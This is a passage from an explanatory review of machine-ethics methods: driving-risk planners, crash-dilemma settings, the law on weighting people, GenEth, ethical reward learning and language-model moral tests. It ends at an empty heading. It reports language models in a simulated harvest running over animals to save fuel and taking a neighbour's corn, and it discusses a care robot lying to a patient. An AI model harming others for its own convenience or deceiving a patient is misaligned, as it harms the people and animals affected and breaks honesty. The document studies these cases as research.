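*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same harm formula and three of the four terms, without the discount for responsibility. Its system, EthicAR, learns by trial and error in a simulator rather than scoring a list of paths. It learns to choose a target speed, a position in the road and a time to reach them, while keeping its accumulated risk below a limit. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training replays them more often.

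They trained it on 1,300 scenarios recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risks under the strictest limit. The standard planner had no risk cost.

| Planner | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR, counting only the car's risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, counting everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

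The selfish version reduced the risk to others by 75%, because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids hitting people. Counting everyone's risk increased the reduction to 82%, but results varied so much between scenarios that this additional improvement is uncertain.

Li and Okhrin conclude from the middle column that counting the risk to others also makes the car itself safer. The comparison isn't quite fair, because both versions had the same numerical limit on cost, but the selfish version's cost includes only the car's own risk and so may have been easier to keep below the limit. Under the loosest limit, the selfish version had the lower risk to the car, at 0.025 against 0.031.

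In one recorded scene, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-way street with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard planner tries to overtake and leaves the cyclist very little room, while EthicAR stays behind. In another scene, the car and an oncoming vehicle are both about to turn left. The standard planner lets the other vehicle go first but comes within 0.4 seconds of a collision.

EthicAR's measure of risk can understate the danger in scenes like the first because it counts a collision as possible only if the most likely paths of the car and the other road user overlap. It therefore assigns zero risk to a path expected to miss a cyclist by ten centimetres, even though a slight wobble would cause a crash.

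Another fault is estimating risk only from what the car knows. When a car comes out of another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its software may calculate with high confidence that the gap is large enough, but the other driver is not sure. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that also estimates risk from the other road user's side, including that person's uncertainty about what the car will do next. The paper compares three versions in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. One version considered risk only from the car's side, one only from the others' side, and one averaged the two.

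Compared with the first version, the average put 7.5% to 8.7% more risk on the car and 8.4% to 22.3% less on each other road user. Considering only the other road users worked worst, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting them better. The balanced version was not always more cautious. It sped up and merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they could not.

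These figures depend on how uncertain the other drivers are. Tolksdorf and colleagues set that uncertainty by hand at three levels instead of measuring it, because models of what other road users expect from a car are still at an early stage. As in the 2022 tests, the other vehicles did not react.

### Five theories in the same crash

All these planners deal with ordinary driving as well as emergencies. Other researchers have concentrated on the moment when a crash is certain. In a University of Sheffield thesis, *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, Millan Blanquel (2021) gave a simulated car five ethical settings, which its owner could choose on the dashboard. Each setting puts the same eight concerns in a different order. These are the first two in each:

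| Setting | First concern | Second concern |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Harm as few people as possible | Do the least damage to people |
| Distributive justice | Do the least damage to people | Harm as few people as possible |
| Kantian | Protect people outside the car | Harm as few people as possible |
| Altruist | Protect people outside the car | Protect passengers |
| Egoist | Protect passengers | Protect people outside the car |

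In the first simulated crash, the car turned left under all five settings, which had the lowest severity score of the available paths. In the second, the car could not avoid the pedestrians without harming its passengers. It drove straight on under the utilitarian setting, harming one person, and turned left under the Kantian and altruist settings to spare the pedestrians. The third crash had two versions with different people at risk. Under the distributive justice setting, the car turned right in both. Under the utilitarian setting, it turned right in one but drove straight on in the other, hitting the pedestrians to protect its passengers.

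The settings do not fully follow the philosophical theories they are named after. A utilitarian would add up the harm, but the utilitarian setting first counts the people harmed. Applied strictly, it would kill one person to avoid bruising two. The trials therefore can't show which theory leads to better driving.

Millan Blanquel also describes ethical valence theory, which Evans and colleagues published in 2020. Under this theory, every road user has a claim to safety, and more vulnerable people have stronger claims. Each claim also has a valence, the weight society gives it. If no action is acceptable, the car chooses one by combining the valences with the expected harm. Features such as age affect the valence, so a young pedestrian can count for more than an older one. Millan Blanquel objects that this could be discriminatory, although the thesis's own list includes a separate concern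 for children and incapacitated people inside the car.

### Whether crash dilemmas matter

Some engineers think work on such crashes addresses a problem that doesn't exist. David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth for self-driving cars, according to Caradisiac's August 2026 *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. On this view, a self-driving car should never end up unable to prevent an accident.

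A self-driving car cannot always avoid a collision by braking. At 50 km/h, it needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road, even if it brakes instantly. If a child runs out from behind a van eight metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time. Had it slowed to 30 km/h beside the van, it would have needed less than five metres, but slowing down for every parked van would make everyone's journey longer. Deciding how much delay to accept for more safety is an ethical choice, and the car makes it before anyone is in danger.

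The IEAI, the ethics institute in Munich that supported the 2022 planner, makes the same point about ordinary driving. A car's choice of when to brake or how much distance to keep also determines who bears more of the risk. A car that leaves a cyclist half a metre instead of a metre and a half saves its passengers a few seconds but puts the cyclist at greater risk, even though it may do this thousands of times without a crash.

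Kirchmair (2023) defends the study of crash dilemmas in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, arguing that with millions of cars on the road, even extraordinary situations become likely. The law has treated the result of a human driver's split-second reaction as something like fate, but programmers decide in advance, so they need to know how high a risk of collision is acceptable, given the harm it would do. Kirchmair wants the law to decide this, not manufacturers or owners. That would rule out a dashboard setting like the one in the Sheffield thesis, unless the law allowed the choice.

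Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, accepts that cars will face emergencies but doubts that they can choose well between victims. Trolley cases assume that each option has a certain outcome, but a car that swerves may hit someone it hasn't detected, lose grip or roll over, and other drivers may react unpredictably. Hölzer therefore thinks that cars should brake by default until they can manage these uncertainties. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral researcher.

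Braking by default has an advantage over scoring because it still works when the forecasts are poor. However, Hölzer gives no crash data to show that it would cause less harm, and braking can also hurt people, such as a motorcyclist close behind. The default also applies only in an emergency. It doesn't determine how fast the car should pass the van or how much room it should leave the cyclist, and those choices arise on every journey. The case for scoring risk is therefore strongest in ordinary driving and weakest in the last second before a crash, when the car has the least time to predict the results of its options.

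### Legal limits on weighting people

According to Hölzer's summary, UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, allows a car to swerve only under three conditions. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for the people in the car and for other road users. It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and it must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than that vehicle can manage.

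If these conditions applied to the two paths in the earlier table, the car would have to brake in its lane, because swerving is less safe both for the passenger and in total. Under the worst-off principle the car would swerve anyway, so a manufacturer could not apply that principle without limits. The second condition also prevents the car from swerving into one person to save five, whatever the totals.

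Germany has the most explicit rule on personal features. Its road traffic act, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes as the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), has covered driverless cars in approved areas since 2021. Such a car needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce damage.
- If it can't avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account, with human life first.
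- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

A 2026 briefing from the Bundestag's research service still describes Germany as a pioneer in this area of law. Under the third requirement, a car may not endanger an older person because a younger one has more years to live. Ethical valence theory would break this rule because it includes weights for age.

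The act does not settle whether a car may endanger one person to save several, since the number of people is not a personal characteristic. Kirchmair considers this gap the main reason why the act is not a good model for other countries, and suggests that a state's duty to protect life might even require a car to save the larger number. The ban on using personal characteristics also covers only unavoidable danger to life, so it does not directly address the small, avoidable risks that a planner distributes in ordinary traffic.

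Personal features can affect a score even without an explicit weight. Older people are more likely to be seriously injured at a given speed, so a severity formula that included age would predict injuries better, but it would also make the car keep further away from older people than from younger ones. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore leave age out, which makes the formula somewhat less accurate, and use only physical facts such as mass, speed and whether someone is inside a vehicle.

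Equal weights do not guarantee equal risk. At the end of 2025, Hölzer wrote that driving systems could not reliably detect age, gender or social status, or always count the people in front of them. But sensors have more trouble with small objects, including children, and training data may contain too few examples of some groups. A planner can give a child the same weight as an adult and still put the child at greater risk, because the car detects the child later. Changing the weights would not correct this. Engineers have to measure how well the car detects people of different sizes and skin tones, since an overall average can hide differences between groups.

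## Learning scores from people, rewards and language models

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights in their driving planner for society to agree on, but few people could say how much a passenger's comfort should count against a cyclist's risk. Most find it easier to say which of two actions is better, and a program can work out a ranking from enough of these comparisons. An agent can also learn from rewards, or a language model can judge the actions.

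### Ethicists compare two actions

GenEth, the program behind the care robot with six actions, learns from pairs of possible actions that an ethicist describes. The ethicist decides which action in each pair is better and rates how far each one satisfies or violates the duties involved. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) works through six cases in which a car could take control from its driver. In one, a driver who is alone sees a bale of hay in the lane and starts to brake. She can't change lanes, and a vehicle close behind will hit her if she brakes suddenly.

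| Duty | Car takes control | Driver keeps control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent harm to people | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The ethicists' verdict is that the car should take control and, presumably, drive into the hay. GenEth keeps only the last column and the verdict. It starts with a principle so general that every action counts as at least as good as every other, then tightens it until it fits all the verdicts. After six cases, one action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

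- It does better on staying in lane.
- It does better on preventing collisions.
- It does better on preventing harm.
- It does better on the speed limit and is at most 1 point worse on harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

Taking control meets the second and third conditions. Leaving the driver in control meets none of them, so the car takes over.

A weighted sum that counts lane-keeping and harm twice and everything else once gives the same verdicts in these six cases, although Anderson and Anderson had proved in earlier work that fixed weights can't capture every relationship between duties.

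The learned conditions also have a gap. Suppose a driver leaves her lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could steer her back. Steering back would better keep the car in its lane, but letting her swerve would better prevent harm. Under the learned conditions, each action is therefore preferable to the other, which GenEth treats as a tie. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything such a car might face. An ethicist could close this gap by adding the case, but only once someone has thought of it.

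In a test of GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They gave the same answer as GenEth 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Excluding that person, the ethicists agreed with GenEth 95 times out of 112 (85%). GenEth had trained on about 60% of the cases in the questions, and agreement on those mainly shows that ethicists agree with one another. Most of the disagreement was about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who refuses treatment.

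The care robot ranks its actions by a principle learned in this way. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows the robot's scores when a medication reminder seems to be due. Every action scores 0 on three further duties, including preventing harm.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
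| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify an overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Adding up the duties, as in the last column, would leave three actions tied. The learned principle selects the reminder, so here keeping a commitment outranks both charging and looking for something useful to do. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running the method on a simulated robot and a real one. These runs show that the method can control a robot, but not that it makes patients better off.

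GenEth supplies only the ranking. The robot sets the duty scores from ten perceptions, such as a low battery or refused medicine, so it can still choose the wrong action if it mishears the patient and wrongly registers a refusal.

### Paying a penalty for each violation

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually finds a policy (a rule for what to do in every state) that brings the highest total reward. Nobody has to list the consequences of actions, because the agent encounters them during training and they affect its rewards.

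Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the agent two rewards. One measures progress on its own task. The other measures how ethically it acts, covering both the norms it must respect and the praiseworthy things it could do. In their example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path and can either throw it aside, which is quick but may hit someone, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer.

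The designer then combines the two into a single reward:

total = own reward + w × ethical reward

The weight w has to be large enough that the agent always scores lower by breaking a norm than by following it. Suppose the quick route is worth 10 to the agent but involves one violation, and the clean route is worth 7. If each violation has an ethical reward of −1, the quick route scores 10 − w, which is less than 7 only if w is more than 3. At exactly 3 the two routes tie, and the agent could learn either.

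As *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* explains, Rodriguez-Soto's group looks for the smallest weight that makes every optimal policy ethically optimal too, so that it interferes as little as possible with learning the task. The smallest weight can still be large. Add a third route worth 8, with a 10% chance of a violation:

| Route | Own reward | Expected violations | Total if w = 2 | w = 4 | w = 11 |
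|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 1 | 8 | 6 | −1 |
| Slightly risky | 8 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Clean | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A weight of 4 rules out the quick route but not the risky one, which is ruled out only if w is more than 10. In general, w has to be more than a route's extra reward divided by its extra expected violations. If the risky route had a 1% chance of a violation instead of 10%, w would have to be more than 100. A large enough weight makes the sum rank actions as strict priority would, as the multiplier of 11 did for danger to people and robots.

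The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The designer must correctly specify which acts break a norm and which deserve praise. The next state must depend only on the current state and the action, which is a standard assumption in this kind of learning. The agent must train until its policy is optimal. Finally, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that the agent can behave ethically, which for them includes always respecting the norms.

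That last assumption is reasonable for an agent carrying rubbish to a bin, but a self-driving car has no path without risk. If every collision counts as a violation, the ethically optimal policy is the one with the fewest expected collisions, however little progress the car makes. A car trained this way might drive very slowly or not at all. The designer could avoid this by counting only risks above some limit as violations, but would then have to choose the limit.

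*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to several values. Its example is a vehicle that balances safety, comfort and achievement, with achievement being the vehicle's own goal. The behaviour it learns depends on how the designer orders the three.

Other systems infer the reward from what people do. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) built one called MORAL, which learns from demonstrations by people who follow different norms and interactively adjusts how much weight each norm gets. They tested it on a delivery task and an emergency task in which norms conflict. Learning from people saves the designer from specifying good behaviour for every situation, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that an agent that copies people learns their habits, ethical or not.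 They think some norms, such as a shopping robot never stealing, are too important to leave to imitation.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a more basic worry about treating moral good as one more reward. Goodness comes in degrees, as rewards do, but in their account an action is either right or wrong. People also care why someone acted. Someone who donates to a medical charity because people are dying gets something right that someone who donates to look good does not, yet both would receive the same reward for donating. The only justification the agent can give for its actions is that it maximised the reward. These objections show that a high ethical reward is weak evidence of good judgment, especially in situations unlike those in training, though they don't show that such an agent will behave badly.

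### When moral theories disagree

Designers who set an ethical reward must decide what counts as ethical, and they may be unsure which moral theory to use. They can give each theory a probability and combine the theories' verdicts. Scallan describes a talk by Marcus Pivato of the Centre d'Économie de la Sorbonne about choiceworthiness, which is how much reason a theory gives for choosing an action. Choiceworthiness plays the same role in moral theory as utility does in rational choice theory. Pivato also presented the idea, from the book *Moral Uncertainty*, of treating the theories as voters.

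Suppose the robot that looks after Mr Smith can lie to get him to exercise, urge him honestly, or leave him alone. Suppose also, for illustration, that the designer gives a 40% probability to a theory concerned only with his health and 60% to one that puts honesty and his own choices first.

| | Lie | Press him honestly | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choiceworthiness, health theory (40%) | 10 | 4 | 0 |
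| Choiceworthiness, respect theory (60%) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum weighted by probability | **4.0** | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Borda count | 0.8 | 1.0 | **1.2** |
| Approval voting | 0.4 | **1.0** | 0.6 |

The weighted sum works like expected utility, and under it the robot lies. In a Borda count, each theory gives 2 points to its favourite action, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, and the points are again weighted by probability. Under this method the robot leaves Mr Smith alone. In approval voting, each theory approves of every action it finds acceptable. If the health theory accepts lying and pressing him honestly, and the respect theory accepts pressing him honestly and leaving him alone, the robot presses him honestly.

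The sum is the hardest to defend here, because it assumes that a point of health and a point of respect have equal value. Doubling the scale of the respect theory would change nothing about either theory, but the totals would become 4.0, 5.2 and 4.8, and the robot would press him honestly instead of lying.

Voting avoids this problem, but the Borda count depends on which actions are on the list. If the designer adds a second, slightly worse way of pressing Mr Smith honestly, the better of the two scores 2.0 and leaving him alone scores 1.8, so the extra option changes the choice even though the robot doesn't select it. Approval voting needs a cutoff for which actions are good enough under each theory. A strict utilitarian theory approves only of the best action, and if the health theory did the same, pressing him and leaving him alone would tie at 0.6. HERA's confidence that an action is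 permissible is in effect an approval vote among its models of what is good.

### Language models choose who gets a kidney

A language model can evaluate almost any situation described to it, without a list of duties or a reward for each act. Its developers train it on large amounts of text and usually on people's ratings of its answers. But the same network both predicts outcomes and assigns values to them, so a bad choice doesn't show whether the prediction or the valuation was wrong.

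In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models choices that earlier studies had given to people. The prompt describes two patients who need the same kidney and lists a few facts about each, such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The team, led from Penn State, presented the work in June 2026, though the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

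When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They were less reliable when the patients differed in number of dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, preferred patients with fewer dependents.

People and models differed more when the facts favored different patients. In one experiment, 289 people compared eight patients who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or with cancer in remission. People generally put age before drinking, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the rare drinker. All four models were applying strict priority, although no designer had specified that rule.

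The models also showed little sign of uncertainty. People went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. That comparison is a little unfair, because one person asked the same question 60 times would probably also repeat the same answer. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single model may advise everyone, so it matters whether its answers reflect the range of human opinion. Their other test is more convincing. When they added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the scenarios and the models hardly ever did. In Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin to avoid responsibility for the outcome.

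The team fine-tuned four smaller language models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 77% of the choices, up from 58% before fine-tuning. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%, so the language model's broader knowledge gave it no advantage here. When a coin flip was allowed, the fine-tuned models started to use it, but over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where people had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where people had flipped.

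None of this shows that the models chose wrongly. The participants had no specified medical training, and most came from Western, wealthy countries. The study also can't fully separate prediction from valuing. A preference for light drinkers could reflect a prediction that the kidney will last longer or a judgement that heavy drinkers deserve it less. Researchers could separate the two by telling the model how many years each patient would gain.

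Researchers can also train models directly on dilemmas. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) takes conflicts between two duties from classic books and uses a logic solver to check that an agent could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed. Each is presented under five ethical frameworks, which gives 780 training prompts. According to the paper's subtitle, rewarding a model by its own assessment of its moral arguments makes it "decisive but pliable". It is doubtful that greater decisiveness improves models that already hesitate less than people do.

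### Animals, rocks and fuel

A model that gives good answers about dilemmas may still act differently when it has a job to do. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest. The tractor steers itself but stops when something is in the way. The model can then drive over it, swerve or leave the pasture. Swerving usually uses 2 units of fuel, and leaving the pasture uses more. Driving over an animal or a hay bale uses no extra fuel, while hitting a rock loses 10 units and dents the tractor.

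The rocks help separate errors in prediction from errors in valuing. A model that misunderstood the controls or ignored negative consequences would also hit rocks, but every model avoided at least 99% of them. Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the models killed animals by choice.

Only one of the two versions of the instructions told the models that they would be scored partly on their morality, and it didn't define morality or mention animals. The table shows how often some of the models drove over an animal in their path.

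| Model | Scored on morality | No mention of morality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Sparing animals didn't require a worse harvest, since GPT-5.6 Terra spared nearly all of them and harvested a larger share of its own crop than any other model. Some models killed animals even when swerving had no downside. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are worth money to the farmer.

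The amount of fuel needed to swerve also mattered, at least for some models. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8. This looks like a trade-off between harm and fuel use, which a designer would express with a weight, but the weight isn't stable. With the usual fuel requirement, removing a short section on how the tractor works cut Sonnet 5's rate from 17.8% to about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 38.7% to about 4%. The section didn't mention animals, although it did say that the tractor flattens whatever is in its path. Switching off Claude Haiku 4.5's step-by-step reasoning raised its rate from 4.5% to 94.3%, even with the moral instruction.

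The instruction also didn't stop any model from taking the neighbour's corn, which they all did under both versions. The game paused for a decision about each animal but listed the neighbour's field as just another destination. Models may therefore weigh a harm only when something draws their attention to it.

The rock test shows that the models act on a stated downside for themselves, but it doesn't show that they predicted what would happen to the animal. GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three animals, all boars, and described one as "safe to pass", so it may have misjudged the consequences. Some models also reasoned that they were playing a game, and a model can reasonably give a simulated pig no value. Still, driving a tractor over a pig has an obvious result, so most of the difference between the two sets of instructions must come from how the models ranked the outcomes.

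An earlier test by the same group, Travel Agent Compassion (2026), is closer to a test of prediction. A model books tickets for travellers and has to recognise, without being told, that an outing might involve harm to animals. Brazilek and colleagues compared the four models that took both tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first of the four on the travel test and last on the farm test, which is what one would expect of a model that recognises harm fairly well but gives up little to prevent it.

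## Which situations each method can handle

Unlike language models, the older methods keep prediction separate from ranking. A designer can therefore choose, for each kind of situation, whether the agent looks up consequences in a list or simulates them.

### What a list needs and what a simulation needs

Vanderelst and Winfield require that the rules in their ethical layer judge an action by its outcome and that the agent be able to predict that outcome. Both conditions also apply to lists. Winfield argues on Robohub that robots that judge consequences are easier to build than robots with duties or virtues, because a robot can estimate consequences.

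A list of effects also requires that the options are known and that each action's effects stay the same, since the designer writes them down in advance. The list must be complete, because a missing effect counts as zero. Nallur calls an agent ethically complete if it can deal with every situation, including those its designer did not anticipate. Nallur doubts that rules fixed in advance can achieve this, and the same doubt applies to lists, which are also fixed in advance.

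A simulation needs models of the robot's controller, its surroundings and the people in them. The simulator must calculate something that reveals the harm, and it must finish its forecast in time for the robot to use it. In their journal article, Vanderelst and Winfield expect the model of people to be the hardest part, but think it only has to be as detailed as the robot's job requires. For example, a shopping robot needs to predict when a customer would welcome help, and researchers have built a model that does this.

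Simulation works well for situations involving physical harm, partly because it started as a safety method. In *Ethical robots* (Robohub, 2013), Winfield calls it "surprisingly easy" to extend the design to cover harm to people. The extension changed whose safety the robot considered, but the robot still measured collisions and falls.

### A walker too fast to stop

Suppose a woman is walking down a corridor towards an open cellar hatch. A care robot is in a side room, two metres from a doorway that opens onto the corridor just before the hatch. It moves at 0.5 metres per second, so it needs four seconds to reach the doorway and block her way. It could also call out, or do nothing. Bumping into the robot scores −1, being startled by a shout scores −2, and falling scores −10. All these numbers are invented.

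A designer using a list might write three equations in HERA's style:

- bump := block
- startled := call out
- fall := not block and not call out

Blocking then has the best score, −1, however fast she walks. A simulation also uses her speed. She is three metres from the doorway, so at 0.6 metres per second she reaches it after five seconds and finds the robot in her way. At 1.2 metres per second she passes through it after 2.5 seconds, and the robot is too slow to catch up.

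| Action | Listed, any speed | Simulated, 0.6 m/s | Simulated, 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block her way | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Call out | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Do nothing | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that uses the list tries to block the fast walker and she falls, while one that uses the simulation calls out. The trials with NAO robots did not include this case. When Vanderelst and Winfield used a single walker, it moved at less than half the robot's speed.

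The designer could repair the list by adding a variable for a fast walker, but that works only from this starting position. If the robot were one metre from the doorway, it would need two seconds and could stop her even at 1.2 metres per second. Blocking works when

robot's distance ÷ robot's speed < walker's distance ÷ walker's speed.

HERA's variables can only be true or false, so the list would depend on a separate small simulator to measure the distances and speeds, do the division and pass on the answer.

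The simulation also depends on a list of assumptions. The person's speed doesn't determine whether she will stop when the robot calls, so the designer has to specify that. If she is wearing headphones, both methods still score calling out at −2, even though she won't hear the call and will fall.

The simulation also needs an accurate estimate of her walking speed. The robot can block her only if she walks at less than 0.75 metres per second. If the tracking system estimates 0.7 and she is walking at 0.8, the robot arrives a quarter of a second too late. A designer can allow for such errors by requiring the robot to arrive a second or two early. The list contains no times, so a designer cannot add such a margin to it.

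### Looking up an outcome or working it out

In their 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield distinguish two ways for a robot to predict the outcome of an action. With association, it looks up a stored link between the action and an outcome, which a designer has programmed or the robot has learned. With simulation, it works out the outcome from models of the robot, the people and the surroundings. Either can be rough or detailed:

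| | Rough | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| **Association** | A table of what follows from delivering a package to each room | A neural network that predicts what the robot's sensors will register after an action |
| **Simulation** | Straight paths at a constant speed | A simulator that models physics and sensors |

HERA falls between the two. The designer stores the causal links, but the program follows them to a result, so it can evaluate a combination of circumstances that nobody has written down as a case.

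Vanderelst and Winfield expect association to take less computing than simulation, while simulation can predict correctly in situations the robot has never encountered. A designer who uses simulation therefore doesn't have to list every hazard in advance. Suppose a delivery robot has a table that lists opening the door to room 221 as dangerous and the door to room 219 as safe. If someone leaves a ladder against the inside of the door to 219, the table is wrong. A simulator could predict that the ladder will fall, provided something has detected the ladder and the simulator models falling objects.

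The advantage is limited because someone still has to specify what counts as a hazard. In the NAO experiments, the team told the robot which table was dangerous, and the simulation only predicted who would reach it. Vanderelst and Winfield also did not compare the two methods experimentally, so the trade-off between speed and handling new situations is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured result.

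Learned simulators also lose some of the advantage. The video model that checks a robot arm's movements prevented a smaller share of hazards on new tasks than on those it had trained on. It predicts what will happen in each new scene, as a simulator does, but like a stored association, it works best on scenes similar to its training examples.

A robot could use both methods, looking up familiar cases and simulating the rest. That would save time, but the robot would have to recognise when a case is unfamiliar. This is difficult in the ladder example because the table has an entry for room 219, and the entry doesn't indicate that anything has changed.

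Simulation can test goals as well as movements. Because the simulator includes a copy of the robot's controller, it can break down "deliver the package to room 221" into opening the door and walking in, and then predict the result. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest doing the same for people. If someone is running down the corridor with a package for room 221, a robot that extrapolates only her current movement would predict that she runs past the room, but one that infers her goal can warn her before she touches the door.

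### Harms that a movement simulator leaves out

The care robot that lies to Mr Smith about the junkyard is a much harder case for simulation. Lindner and colleagues list his false belief as a bad consequence, but a simulator of movement has no variable for what he believes. It could at best predict that he gets up and exercises after the lie and stays in his armchair after an honest reminder. If the robot scores only those outcomes, the lie has no drawback. A more detailed physical simulator might predict the strain on his knees, but it still wouldn't represent the deception.

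Breaches of privacy pose a similar problem. Suppose the robot notices that Mr Smith has stopped taking his tablets, and it can tell either his nurse or his daughter. Both actions leave everyone in the same place, so the simulator gives them the same score, even though Mr Smith may care very much whether his nurse or his daughter knows.

A list can include such harms, but the designer still has to decide how bad they are, or whether they are bad at all. Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, describe an early version of the home with the games console. Playing video games counts as bad for the child, though it keeps the child quiet. The home can switch on the game, switch it on and remind the mother to wrap the Christmas presents, or do nothing. Each of three rules selects a different option:

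- The utilitarian rule switches on the game without a reminder, because the mother will then watch her favourite programme, which has a higher value than wrapping presents.
- The Kantian rule adds the reminder, because the child will benefit from the presents.
- Double effect does nothing, because both other options use something bad for the child as a means.

In the 2021 version of the home, playing games in the evening counts as good for the children. The game would then no longer be objectionable under double effect. Simulating the children's movements would not help the designer choose between the two versions.

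These examples support Dennis and Fisher's 2018 argument that simulation suits safety but not free will and autonomy. For privacy, they say that simulating how information spreads might be enough to assess the risk on a large network such as social media, but probably not in a small group such as a family and its health workers. They don't explain the difference, but the example of the tablets suggests a reason. On a social network, the number of people a message reaches is a fair measure of exposure. In Mr Smith's case, the message reaches one person either way, and what matters is who that person is and what he has agreed to.

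### Whether better models of people answer the argument

Vanderelst and Winfield were more hopeful a year earlier. They thought a robot with a good enough model of people could simulate their internal states, including emotions. One of their examples is RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable a person is while it lifts her out of bed. This shows that simulation can cover more than movements and collisions. But her comfort depends largely on how the robot holds her, which it can measure, whereas it has no comparable measurement for whether she has been deceived.

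A simulator can still include assumptions about what people will believe. Bremner and colleagues describe their robot's assumptions about how the person will act as a "crude form of theory of mind", meaning a model for predicting what others will do. The robot in the shell game could predict where a misleading gesture would send the person. But it scored only her distance from the wrong place, so a lie that sent her to the right place would have scored as well as the truth.

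The designer could make the lie itself lower the score by adding a variable for what the person believes. If the robot points left, the simulated person believes that left is the correct way, and the score drops by a fixed penalty if that belief is false. The simulator would then predict the false belief, but the designer would still set the penalty. For Mr Smith, the model would also have to predict whether he believes the story about the junkyard, which is much harder than predicting that someone will follow a pointing arm.

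Language models avoid the missing-variable problem because they can describe beliefs, embarrassment and broken promises in words. The tests of 2025 and 2026 give only indirect evidence of how reliably they could forecast such effects. Models often misjudged how severe an injury would be after an action, and in the simulated harvest a small change to the instructions greatly altered how many animals some models killed. Neither test measured whether a model can predict how a lie or a disclosure would affect a particular person. These results make it doubtful that a robot should rely on such forecasts, but they don't show that reliable forecasts are impossible.

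Dennis and Fisher's argument is therefore strong against the movement simulators that robots have used, but weaker against simulation in general. Part of it would hold even if the forecast were perfect. Telling Mr Smith's daughter may well be a breach unless he has agreed that the robot may talk to her, even if he never finds out and nothing else changes. A model's prediction that he would probably agree is not the same as his agreement, so the robot has to ask him or keep a record of what he has allowed.

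### Several predictors and one decision

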